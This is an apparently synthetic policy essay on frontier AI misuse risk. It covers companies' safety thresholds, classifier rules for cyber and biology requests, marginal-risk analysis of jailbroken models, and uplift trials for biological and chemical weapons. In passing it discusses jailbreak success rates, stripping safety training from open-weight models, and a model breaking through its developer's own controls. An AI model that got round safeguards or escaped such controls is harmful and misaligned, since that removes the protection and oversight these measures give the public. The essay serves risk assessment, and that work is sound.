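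Google DeepMind was still using its tracked levels in October, when Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under its framework, Google DeepMind also takes into account what competitors have released. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, it judges that its own release would probably add little risk. OpenAI likewise allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards.

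Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names categories of risk but leaves each company to define its own levels of capability, so it has no equivalent of High or Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with the code. It describes cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact they can achieve. That description covers help to human hackers, which the automation threshold can miss. Legal duties have also made the list of risks longer. The document includes nuclear and radiological risks and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track as closely as biology or cyber.

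### Drawing lines inside a dual-use field

A threshold applies to a whole model, while a classifier has to decide about each request. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use covers activities that offer attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, sabotaging physical equipment and hiding from security software. The classifiers are meant to block all of it.
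- High-risk dual use covers breaking into systems, developing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic expects to block this until it can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.
- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence and includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that existing tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but still blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
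- Benign use includes secure coding, debugging, installing software updates and investigating incidents. Any block here is probably a false positive.

Anthropic divides capabilities by the balance between attack and defence, but it also prohibits some techniques that it admits defenders regularly use, because those techniques could do so much harm and often appear in real attacks. It classes security assessments of industrial control systems as high-risk dual use, so the people who protect power stations and water plants lose help that an ordinary web developer may get. Some of its distinctions are very fine. For example, it considers it benign to take malware apart to understand it, but prohibits debugging it.

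Anthropic classifies finding flaws as high or low risk depending on whether other models can do it too. A request can therefore move from high to low risk when a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable 5 has not changed. The flaws in the Amazon report would count as low risk, since older models also found them. Anthropic makes no similar allowance for exploits, so the exploit demonstration would still count as high-risk dual use, even though every model in Anthropic's comparison managed it. This caution is defensible because an exploit is closer to an attack, but it means that a bypass can unblock "high-risk" material without giving an attacker any new capability.

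As a precaution, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with ordinary questions about symptoms or schoolwork. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. On 7 August, it reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests were being passed to a less capable model. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

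The 85 per cent figure measures how much less the classifier interrupts people. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't give a rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement let more dangerous material through. Anthropic is still deliberately stricter on biology than on cyber. It tries to let some dual-use security work through, but blocks dual-use biology as a class because it thinks a mistake could be catastrophic. Some of the blocked work is plainly valuable. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

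### Whether biology or cyber should come first

The case for putting biology first is that its worst outcome would be larger and more permanent than that of other kinds of misuse. After a cyber jailbreak, a developer can close accounts and warn software makers, and victims can repair most of the damage. Once a contagious pathogen has been released, a better classifier can't stop it from spreading. Biological capabilities also help defenders less in the short run than cyber capabilities do, because a new vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software fix.

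The case for prioritizing cyber capabilities is that the harm is more immediate. US officials acted on this concern in June, criminals already use AI tools, and Astra has crossed OpenAI's highest threshold. An attacker can use a cyber jailbreak on the day it becomes public. OpenAI also argues that a model that could act alone for long periods and break through the company's own technical controls could compromise the company's ability to track and limit every other risk, including biological ones. This is a strong reason to worry about cyber capability, but a weaker reason to worry about jailbreaks in particular, since a model could break through those controls without any malicious user.

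The two sides are partly answering different questions. Strict blocking matters more in biology because one failure could do so much harm, while responding quickly to reported bypasses matters more in cyber because so many people are ready to use them. The weakest point in the biological case is the assumption that attackers mainly lack expertise. If they mainly lack laboratory skill, a chatbot that answers every question may raise their chance of success very little, and cyber would then deserve priority for blocking as well.

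## Choosing what to compare a jailbroken model with

The ranking of biology against cyber depended on how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success. Measuring that increase requires comparing the attacker's chance with the model to the chance without it, but people who look at a jailbreak usually see only the first. A jailbroken model might give an accurate, detailed description of a pandemic pathogen, which looks alarming, but an encyclopaedia may contain much the same description. The model's answer shows that a safeguard failed, but whether it puts anyone in more danger depends on what the attacker would otherwise have used.

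Marginal risk is the expected harm a model adds beyond what an attacker could do with the baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge they would have without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. The framework also suits jailbroken closed models, since in both cases the attacker gets the capability without the refusals.

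### The six steps

The framework borrows from threat modelling, the method security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An assessor should:

1. Name the threat, including how an attacker would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the existing risk despite those defences.
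5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step depends heavily on the second and third. A model-written scam email adds little danger if the spam filter catches it as easily as one written by a person.

Kapoor and Bommasani's team applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. A 2023 study of biological weapons identified its threat clearly but did not compare the models with information on the internet. A study of targeted scam emails did not examine whether the emails would get past email services' protections. A study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual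 abuse material covered every step.

Kapoor and colleagues say that these gaps don't make the studies wrong. But the studies can't show by themselves that open-weight models increase the danger. They also can't show that the danger is small, though people sometimes cite the six-out-of-seven result as evidence that it is.

The team also worked through two cases of its own. It judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for the job, the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models, and defenders could use the same models. It judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an image model to depict a particular person, the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and there were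 already victims.

In reaching its 2024 verdict on software flaws, the team openly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos 5's success with the Firefox flaws has since put that assumption in doubt. This doesn't prove that attackers now have the upper hand, but the analysis needs redoing before anyone relies on the verdict. The sixth step is useful because it helps later readers tell when a verdict no longer holds.

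### One output, six baselines

Suppose a jailbroken model reads the code of a widely used program, finds a flaw that nobody has reported, and explains how an attacker could exploit it. The table shows how that output would be judged against each of six baselines.

| What the attacker would otherwise use | How much the output adds |
|---|---|
| No tools | A very large amount for almost anyone. |
| Web search | A large amount, because nobody has published the flaw. If someone had, almost nothing. |
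| Textbooks and experts | A moderate amount. A hired expert could find the flaw, but it would take more time and money. |
| Existing software | Little if free flaw-finding tools catch this kind of flaw, and a lot if they miss it. |
| Other closed models | Little if one of them gives the answer freely, more if the attacker would have to jailbreak it too. |
| Open-weight models with safeguards removed | Nothing if one of them finds the flaw. Otherwise, the advantage lasts until one can. |

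Almost all real attackers have some tools, but people reacting to a screenshot of a jailbreak compare the model by default with having none. Web search is a much fairer baseline for a novice. In its governance framework, OpenAI places a model in the lowest tier of biological risk if it gives minimal advantage over public information or search engines. A model can still help a novice when every fact is public, because the novice may not know which facts matter or how to fit them together.

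Experts are a realistic baseline only for attackers who can find and pay them, and an expert may still refuse or call the police. Software is a more dependable source of help than an expert, at least for cyberattacks. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of the US agency's 2024 report on open-weight models, notes that attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years before language models arrived.

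Using another closed model as the baseline makes a jailbreak look less serious, as in Anthropic's replication of the Fable 5 findings. The comparison is fair if the other model answers without a jailbreak, but if it refuses, the assessor has to count the effort of jailbreaking it, which may be small. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

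Open-weight models with their safeguards removed are usually the hardest comparison for anyone who wants to show that a jailbreak matters. They are cheap to modify. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200. Using them also leaves no logs with a developer, and nobody can withdraw them. An attacker might reasonably prefer a somewhat weaker model of this kind to a stronger one that its developer monitors.

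This baseline also rises quickly. The 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the gap at about three months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put it at six to seven months for hacking. The new abilities attackers gain from a jailbreak today may therefore be available from open-weight models by next summer.

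An attacker will pick the best of these options, so the assessor should compare the jailbroken model with the best one that attacker could realistically use. Comparing it with an average of the alternatives, or with whichever is easiest to test, would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five groups a year attempt some attack, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success using web search and ordinary tools. The expected number of successes is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. If a jailbroken model doubles each group's chance, the expected number rises to 5 × 0.002 = 0.01 a year, so the model adds 0.005 expected successes a year. If each success would kill 10,000 people, the model adds 50 expected deaths a year.

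*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Saying only that the model doubles the chance of success would therefore be misleading here. If the groups had started with a one-in-a-million chance, the same doubling would have added a thousandth as much to their chance of success.

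The baseline could instead be an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If the groups could already use one, each would have a 0.0018 chance of success, and the jailbroken model would add only 5 × 0.0002 = 0.001 expected successes a year, a fifth of the earlier figure. The total would still be 0.01, but most of the increase would now be attributed to the open-weight model.

A model may also tempt more people to try. If the number of attempts rises from five to eight, then against the original baseline the total becomes 8 × 0.002 = 0.016 and the model adds 0.011, more than double the first estimate. The earlier formula, N × Δp × L, assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. When it changes,

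marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × L,

where p is each attempt's chance of success, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the model.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates every quantity for a world where attackers have no language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. The historical frequencies are the weak point, because biological attacks, unlike cybercrime, are so rare that an assessor could easily be wrong about their baseline probability, p₀, by a factor of ten. If the model doubles p₀, the estimate of marginal risk will be wrong by the same factor.

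### Who the attacker is

The figures above might suit trained scientists. The next table, also invented, adds novices and a state team.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Extra expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 in 1,000,000 | 0.00095 |
| Trained scientist | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 0.005 |
| State team | 1 | 200 in 1,000 | 210 in 1,000 | 0.01 |

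The state team adds the most risk even though its chance of success rises by only a twentieth, while the novices, whose chance rises twentyfold, add the least. A study that reports only how many times better people did with the model would rank these attackers in the wrong order.

The state team's row is also the easiest to dispute. Such a team employs specialists and can run an open-weight model or build its own, which would be safer than sending its plans to an American company. Once the baseline includes those options, a jailbreak of a commercial model may add almost nothing. Scientists are harder to place because they probably don't need help in their own specialty, but a model could provide expertise from a neighbouring field that they would otherwise have to recruit a colleague for.

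Novices can do the least without the model, so the risk it adds through them depends largely on whether it gets them past the practical barriers. If it raised their chance of success to one in a thousand, they would add about 0.05 expected successes a year, ten times as many as the scientists. That possibility is a good reason for companies to set their lower biological thresholds around people with only basic training. It also means that an assessor who reports uplift without saying who receives it omits most of the finding.

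### Many small increases

Suppose each new model adds 10 per cent to the total risk from what was already available. If that risk starts at 0.005 expected successes a year, the first release adds only 0.0005, which seems tolerable. After 24 such releases the total is about 0.049, nearly ten times the starting level, even though assessors never found a rise of more than 10 per cent from any one release.

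The main objection to marginal risk, raised by several research groups, is that small increases in risk can add up unnoticed when each new model is compared with existing ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the use of this baseline a "slippery slope", above all for open-weight models, which a developer can't take back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to the frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Part of the problem is that developers use different baselines. Some compare a model with human performance, and others with an earlier year, their own last model or a competitor's.

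*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most people would not forgive that laboratory just because others were equally careless. One commenter replied that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's share of the risk is still large. A further reply considered three developers who are each, independently, 80 per cent likely to cause the harm.

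If three developers' models each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 per cent. Removing any one model lowers this to 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 3.2 percentage points. The three shares add up to 9.6 points, so about 90 points of the risk appear in no developer's assessment.

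The laboratory analogy is weaker for jailbreaks than for leaks. Each leaky laboratory is a separate source of accidents, whereas a second copy of an answer that attackers can already get does little extra harm. The post is therefore right to condemn the excuse when models create new chances of disaster, but it is much less persuasive when one model duplicates another. In practice, models are seldom exact duplicates. A new one is usually a bit better or easier to use, and these improvements cause the small increases in risk.

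One remedy is to fix the baseline at a past date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Measured against a fixed baseline, the 24th model in the example represents a nearly tenfold rise in risk. OpenAI defines its lower biological threshold relative to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic defines its upper one relative to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

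A fixed baseline gets harder to use every year. Researchers who want to test what people can do with the tools of 2021 have to keep participants away from AI, which is now built into search engines, and can't remove what participants have already learned from it. A fixed baseline is also a poor guide to decisions about individual models. If attackers can get the same help from five other models, withdrawing the sixth won't reduce their capabilities to the 2021 level.

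Another remedy is an absolute limit on the total risk society will accept, whatever the starting point. This answers the objection because the limit stays the same however many steps lead to it. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study from the research centre GovAI, acknowledges that absolute risk is generally harder to measure than marginal risk. Someone would also have to divide an industry-wide limit among companies, and no company can do that alone.

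It makes sense to use the two kinds of baseline for different decisions. An official deciding whether to withdraw one jailbroken model should compare it with what attackers would switch to the next day. Someone deciding whether the whole industry needs stronger safeguards should use a fixed baseline or an absolute limit, because a comparison with present-day alternatives hides the overall increase in risk.

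The moving baseline is still easy to adopt without noticing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would give open-weight models lighter scrutiny the further they fall behind the best closed ones, although it accepts that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm a model will eventually cause. Under that rule, a model that required the most intensive testing one year could qualify for simplified checks two years later with the same abilities.

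### When a rival releases an equally risky model

Whenever a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, strict safeguards on a company's own model prevent less harm but still annoy customers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could end up behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

According to the GovAI study, which examined company policies on this point, matching a rival's weaker safeguards would probably not leave total risk unchanged. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of users, so a popular model with fewer safeguards does more damage even if a similar one exists elsewhere. The study also describes a sudden version of the decline, in which one company lowers its safeguards and prompts many others to do the same at once.

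Google DeepMind's framework has the loosest wording of the three main ones. It lets the company consider rivals' models alongside the effectiveness of its own safeguards, the scope of the release and the record of past harm. The clause doesn't require the company to announce that a rival's model influenced the decision, or to stay safer than that rival. The framework also says that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. This is true, but a company could also use it as a reason to drop those safeguards.

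OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but it must first rigorously confirm that release. It must also judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

The public announcement is an improvement on Google DeepMind's version, because outsiders can at least object. The other conditions are weaker than they look. "Meaningfully" applies to one adjustment at a time, so a series of small ones could pass. Keeping stronger safeguards than the other developer is easy if that developer has almost none. The framework's baselines also don't match. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether it is biologically dangerous, but can then use the least careful current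 competitor to decide how much protection the model needs.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to bring its own models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but careless developers can make it too.

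Anthropic has replaced the promise with rules about disclosure and approval. It must say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's contribution to that risk is small. If it goes ahead when the industry-wide danger is high, and justifies this partly by arguing that its marginal risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the decision without the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

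The policy also commits Anthropic to stronger safeguards in some cases. Anthropic will delay a model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will match its competitors if all of them have strong protections. Both commitments apply only to models that can automate AI research, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its biology skills wouldn't trigger them. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic instead promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, regardless of what rivals do. This is the kind of fixed minimum the objection calls for. But the policy has no cyber threshold, so it sets no such minimum for the capabilities behind the June order.

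## Measuring the help given to makers of biological and chemical weapons

Nobody has observed how much a chatbot changes an attacker's chance of making a biological or chemical weapon, and researchers can't ask volunteers to try making one, so they measure substitutes. Tests of what a model knows give the weakest evidence. Expert grading of written plans is somewhat better, and trials that compare plans written with and without a model are better still. The strongest evidence comes from laboratory trials, in which people attempt harmless tasks that need some of the same skills. Because these trials are slow and expensive, there has been only one large one, compared with many knowledge tests.

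### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of hard, practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. To get a question right, a person or model must pick out every true statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reports in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221.

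Although scores like these are good evidence that the model has the knowledge, they are weak evidence of how much it would help an attacker, because experts wrote the questions in technical language and already knew what to ask. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which detail matters, or even that anything has gone wrong.

Small differences between models' scores also mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic has dropped several other tests because an older model had already reached the top of the scale, and it plans to retire an automated DNA-design test because it doubts that a passing design would be biologically viable.

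### Expert grading

Anthropic also asks specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence to develop a catastrophic scenario with a model and then rate the help it gave. They score that help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. They separately judge whether the resulting plan would work.

More than a dozen experts rated Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026. Their median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 later that year also gave a median rating of 2.

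Grading reveals weaknesses that a multiple-choice test misses. Mythos Preview tended to propose complicated approaches where simple ones would do, and it stated guesses as confidently as established facts. It also elaborated on bad ideas instead of challenging them. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to question the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried them forward. One expert warned that a model may seem most helpful in fields the user knows least about, partly because the user can't spot its mistakes.

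Grading lacks a comparison group. An expert who produces a decent plan with a model might have produced the same plan without it, so the expert has to guess how much the model helped.

### Planning trials

A planning trial deals with this by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then scoring both groups' plans.

Two trials from 2024 found no clear effect. In one, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study used 15 teams and models from summer 2023, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would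 still appear about 64 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's 2024 study tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant.

A 2025 trial by Anthropic found a much bigger effect. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, looked for such trials at seven developers and found one only at Anthropic.

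To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorate-level training but no weapons experience. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, which graders checked for 18 possible errors, each serious enough to make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten using the older Opus 4.6. They also wrote significantly better protocols than the six people who had only the internet. But none of the protocols would have worked, and even the best one written with Mythos Preview contained two fatal errors.

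Groups this small make it hard to tell the model's effect from that of other factors. In an earlier round, ten people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, fewer than the people who later used its successor. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, and this difference may have mattered as much as the model.

Gupta and colleagues designed their framework for a far larger trial, run by Amazon with 527 participants. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. Participants planned a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group used a pre-release model from the start, a second used only a search engine, and a third planned with the search engine and revised the plan with the model on a second day. Experts then scored each plan without knowing whether a model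 had helped.

Amazon's team counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It had to meet both conditions for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise. Uplift did not meet this standard for biology or chemistry, but it did for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the model no longer exceeded its thresholds.

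This rule is good at preventing false alarms, but it could miss a real danger. A model would pass if it greatly helped people write new plans but did nothing for people revising old ones. The experts' absolute estimates also deserve less trust than the comparison between groups. The experts put the average chance that a model-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6 per cent or more, which looks high for a lone novice with a fictional budget of $7,500.

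### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people on biology problems instead of attack plans. The team, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

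That is strong evidence that models help novices answer hard questions, but the novices' accuracy without models was very low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the accuracies as about 5 per cent without models and 17 per cent with them. The ratio of those rounded figures, 3.4, is within the paper's interval, but novices with models still got about five answers in six wrong.

The novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI help, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. The sample was also small for the written and multiple-choice questions, which only ten of the 57 participants did, alternating between having models and not having them. The other 47 typically did one programming task each.

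The models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the trial probably understates how much the models could help someone who had learned to use them well.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. Their organisation, Active Site, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

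Participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

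Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the model group succeeded.

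Participants with access to the models and those without both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, those with access came to think the models had helped them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

Anthropic's 2.53, Zhang's 4.16 and Active Site's slight disadvantage measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends separately measuring help with finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. A model could be excellent at helping people find information and plan experiments but nearly useless for physical work, which would be consistent with most of these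 results.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

The Active Site trial is too imprecise to show whether chatbots help novices make viruses, though people often cite it as evidence that they don't. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the internet group's rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Loosely, this interval covers the true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the internet group's true success rate was the observed 6.6 per cent, the interval runs from a success rate of about 1.6 per cent with models to about 17 per cent. So the models might have greatly reduced the novices' chance of success, left it unchanged, or more than doubled it.

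The interval is this wide because only nine people finished. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8 per cent and the main result would have favoured the models.

Active Site chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer people did. At the actual success rate, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Its results therefore can't rule out a doubling.

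Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, which included a basic measuring exercise and a final laboratory analysis. This gave an estimated 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect was positive. (The two intervals come from different calculations and have the same upper end by coincidence.) The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than a planned test, but it uses much more of the data.

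The trial is more useful as evidence against a very large effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future repeat of the study with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Five is well above 2.62, so the trial is decent evidence that models from mid-2025 did not help novices that much with these tasks.

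### Why newer models may help more

Some of the novices in the Active Site trial failed because the models gave them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports this from SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of the trial, which used the participants' notebooks and chat logs.

The reanalysis suggests that the original count understated how often people succeeded at the hands-on part of the DNA assembly task. In that count, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them went on to succeed, a rate of 21 per cent, which made it look as if a lack of hands-on skill had stopped the rest. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people who had requested any materials used the wrong components and another four used the wrong method. Of the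 remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent.

The 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41 per cent is probably too optimistic for novices in general. Still, a model can choose components entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and that they answer badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with current models would plausibly show more uplift, though this is only a prediction.

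Trials take so long that their results lag behind the newest models. Active Site's participants used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 becoming available partway through, and the paper came out in February 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay on that trial, says that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules and proposes running new ones about every six months. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This seems right, since a company that waits for the results will have already replaced the model that was tested.

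A newer model isn't always more dangerous, at least by these measures. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer one equally or less helpful.

### How harmless tasks differ from making a weapon

In some ways, Active Site's novices had a much easier job than an attacker would. They had a working laboratory and materials, so they didn't have to buy anything, set up equipment or keep their work secret. The team also simplified some tasks, particularly the DNA assembly, and let people attempt tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish, so a novice who passed every test would still be a long way from making a weapon.

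An attacker would have it easier in other ways. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker could keep going for years, recruit someone with experience, or pick a simpler project. Participants also used general chatbots, not specialised biology software, which has since improved.

These differences affect both groups in a trial, so it is hard to tell whether they raise or lower the measured uplift. Supplying the laboratory, for example, makes success more likely for everyone. If models are especially helpful for finding suppliers and setting up equipment, the trial misses some of their value. If those steps would defeat nearly everyone with or without a model, the trial makes models look more useful to an attacker than they are. GovAI's essay says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate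 or underestimate real effects.

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the know-how normally picked up through laboratory work. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity specialists give it too much weight, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Active Site's results partly support this. Growing cells is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Such a low barrier raises the overall danger, but it also means that the novices needed the models less for that task, so the models don't necessarily add more to the danger.

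Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They base this on examples of what models can explain, and none of the trials shows people developing a weapon with a model's help. The trials don't refute the conclusion either, because none tested a determined, experienced person in a laboratory. In the planning trials, trained biologists only wrote plans, and the large laboratory trial used novices.

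### Chemistry

The evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner. None of the laboratory work described above involved chemical synthesis, and expert grading has relied on very few people. Anthropic had two chemical weapons specialists grade Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5.1, two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, the lowest score. With so few graders, the result depends heavily on which experts the company asked.

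Amazon's trial, which had 137 people in its chemistry groups, is the best evidence available. The model didn't improve the scientific quality of their plans, but when people used it to revise an existing plan, it improved some of the non-scientific parts by an amount close to Amazon's threshold.

The chemistry results also show that good explanations can be of little help. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases, compared with 19 per cent of the biological ones, yet there was no material uplift in either field. The search engine may have supplied enough of the same information, or the novices may have been unable to use what they were told. Either way, the gap between 69 and 19 per cent is a reason to doubt the assumption in OpenAI's framework that biology tests can stand in for chemistry tests.

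### What the trials mean for a jailbreak

A trial is most relevant to jailbreaks if its participants could get answers that an ordinary user can't. The trials differ a lot in this respect.

| Trial | Safeguards during the trial | Relevance to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | On. Participants ran into refusals. | May understate what a jailbroken version of the same models could do. |
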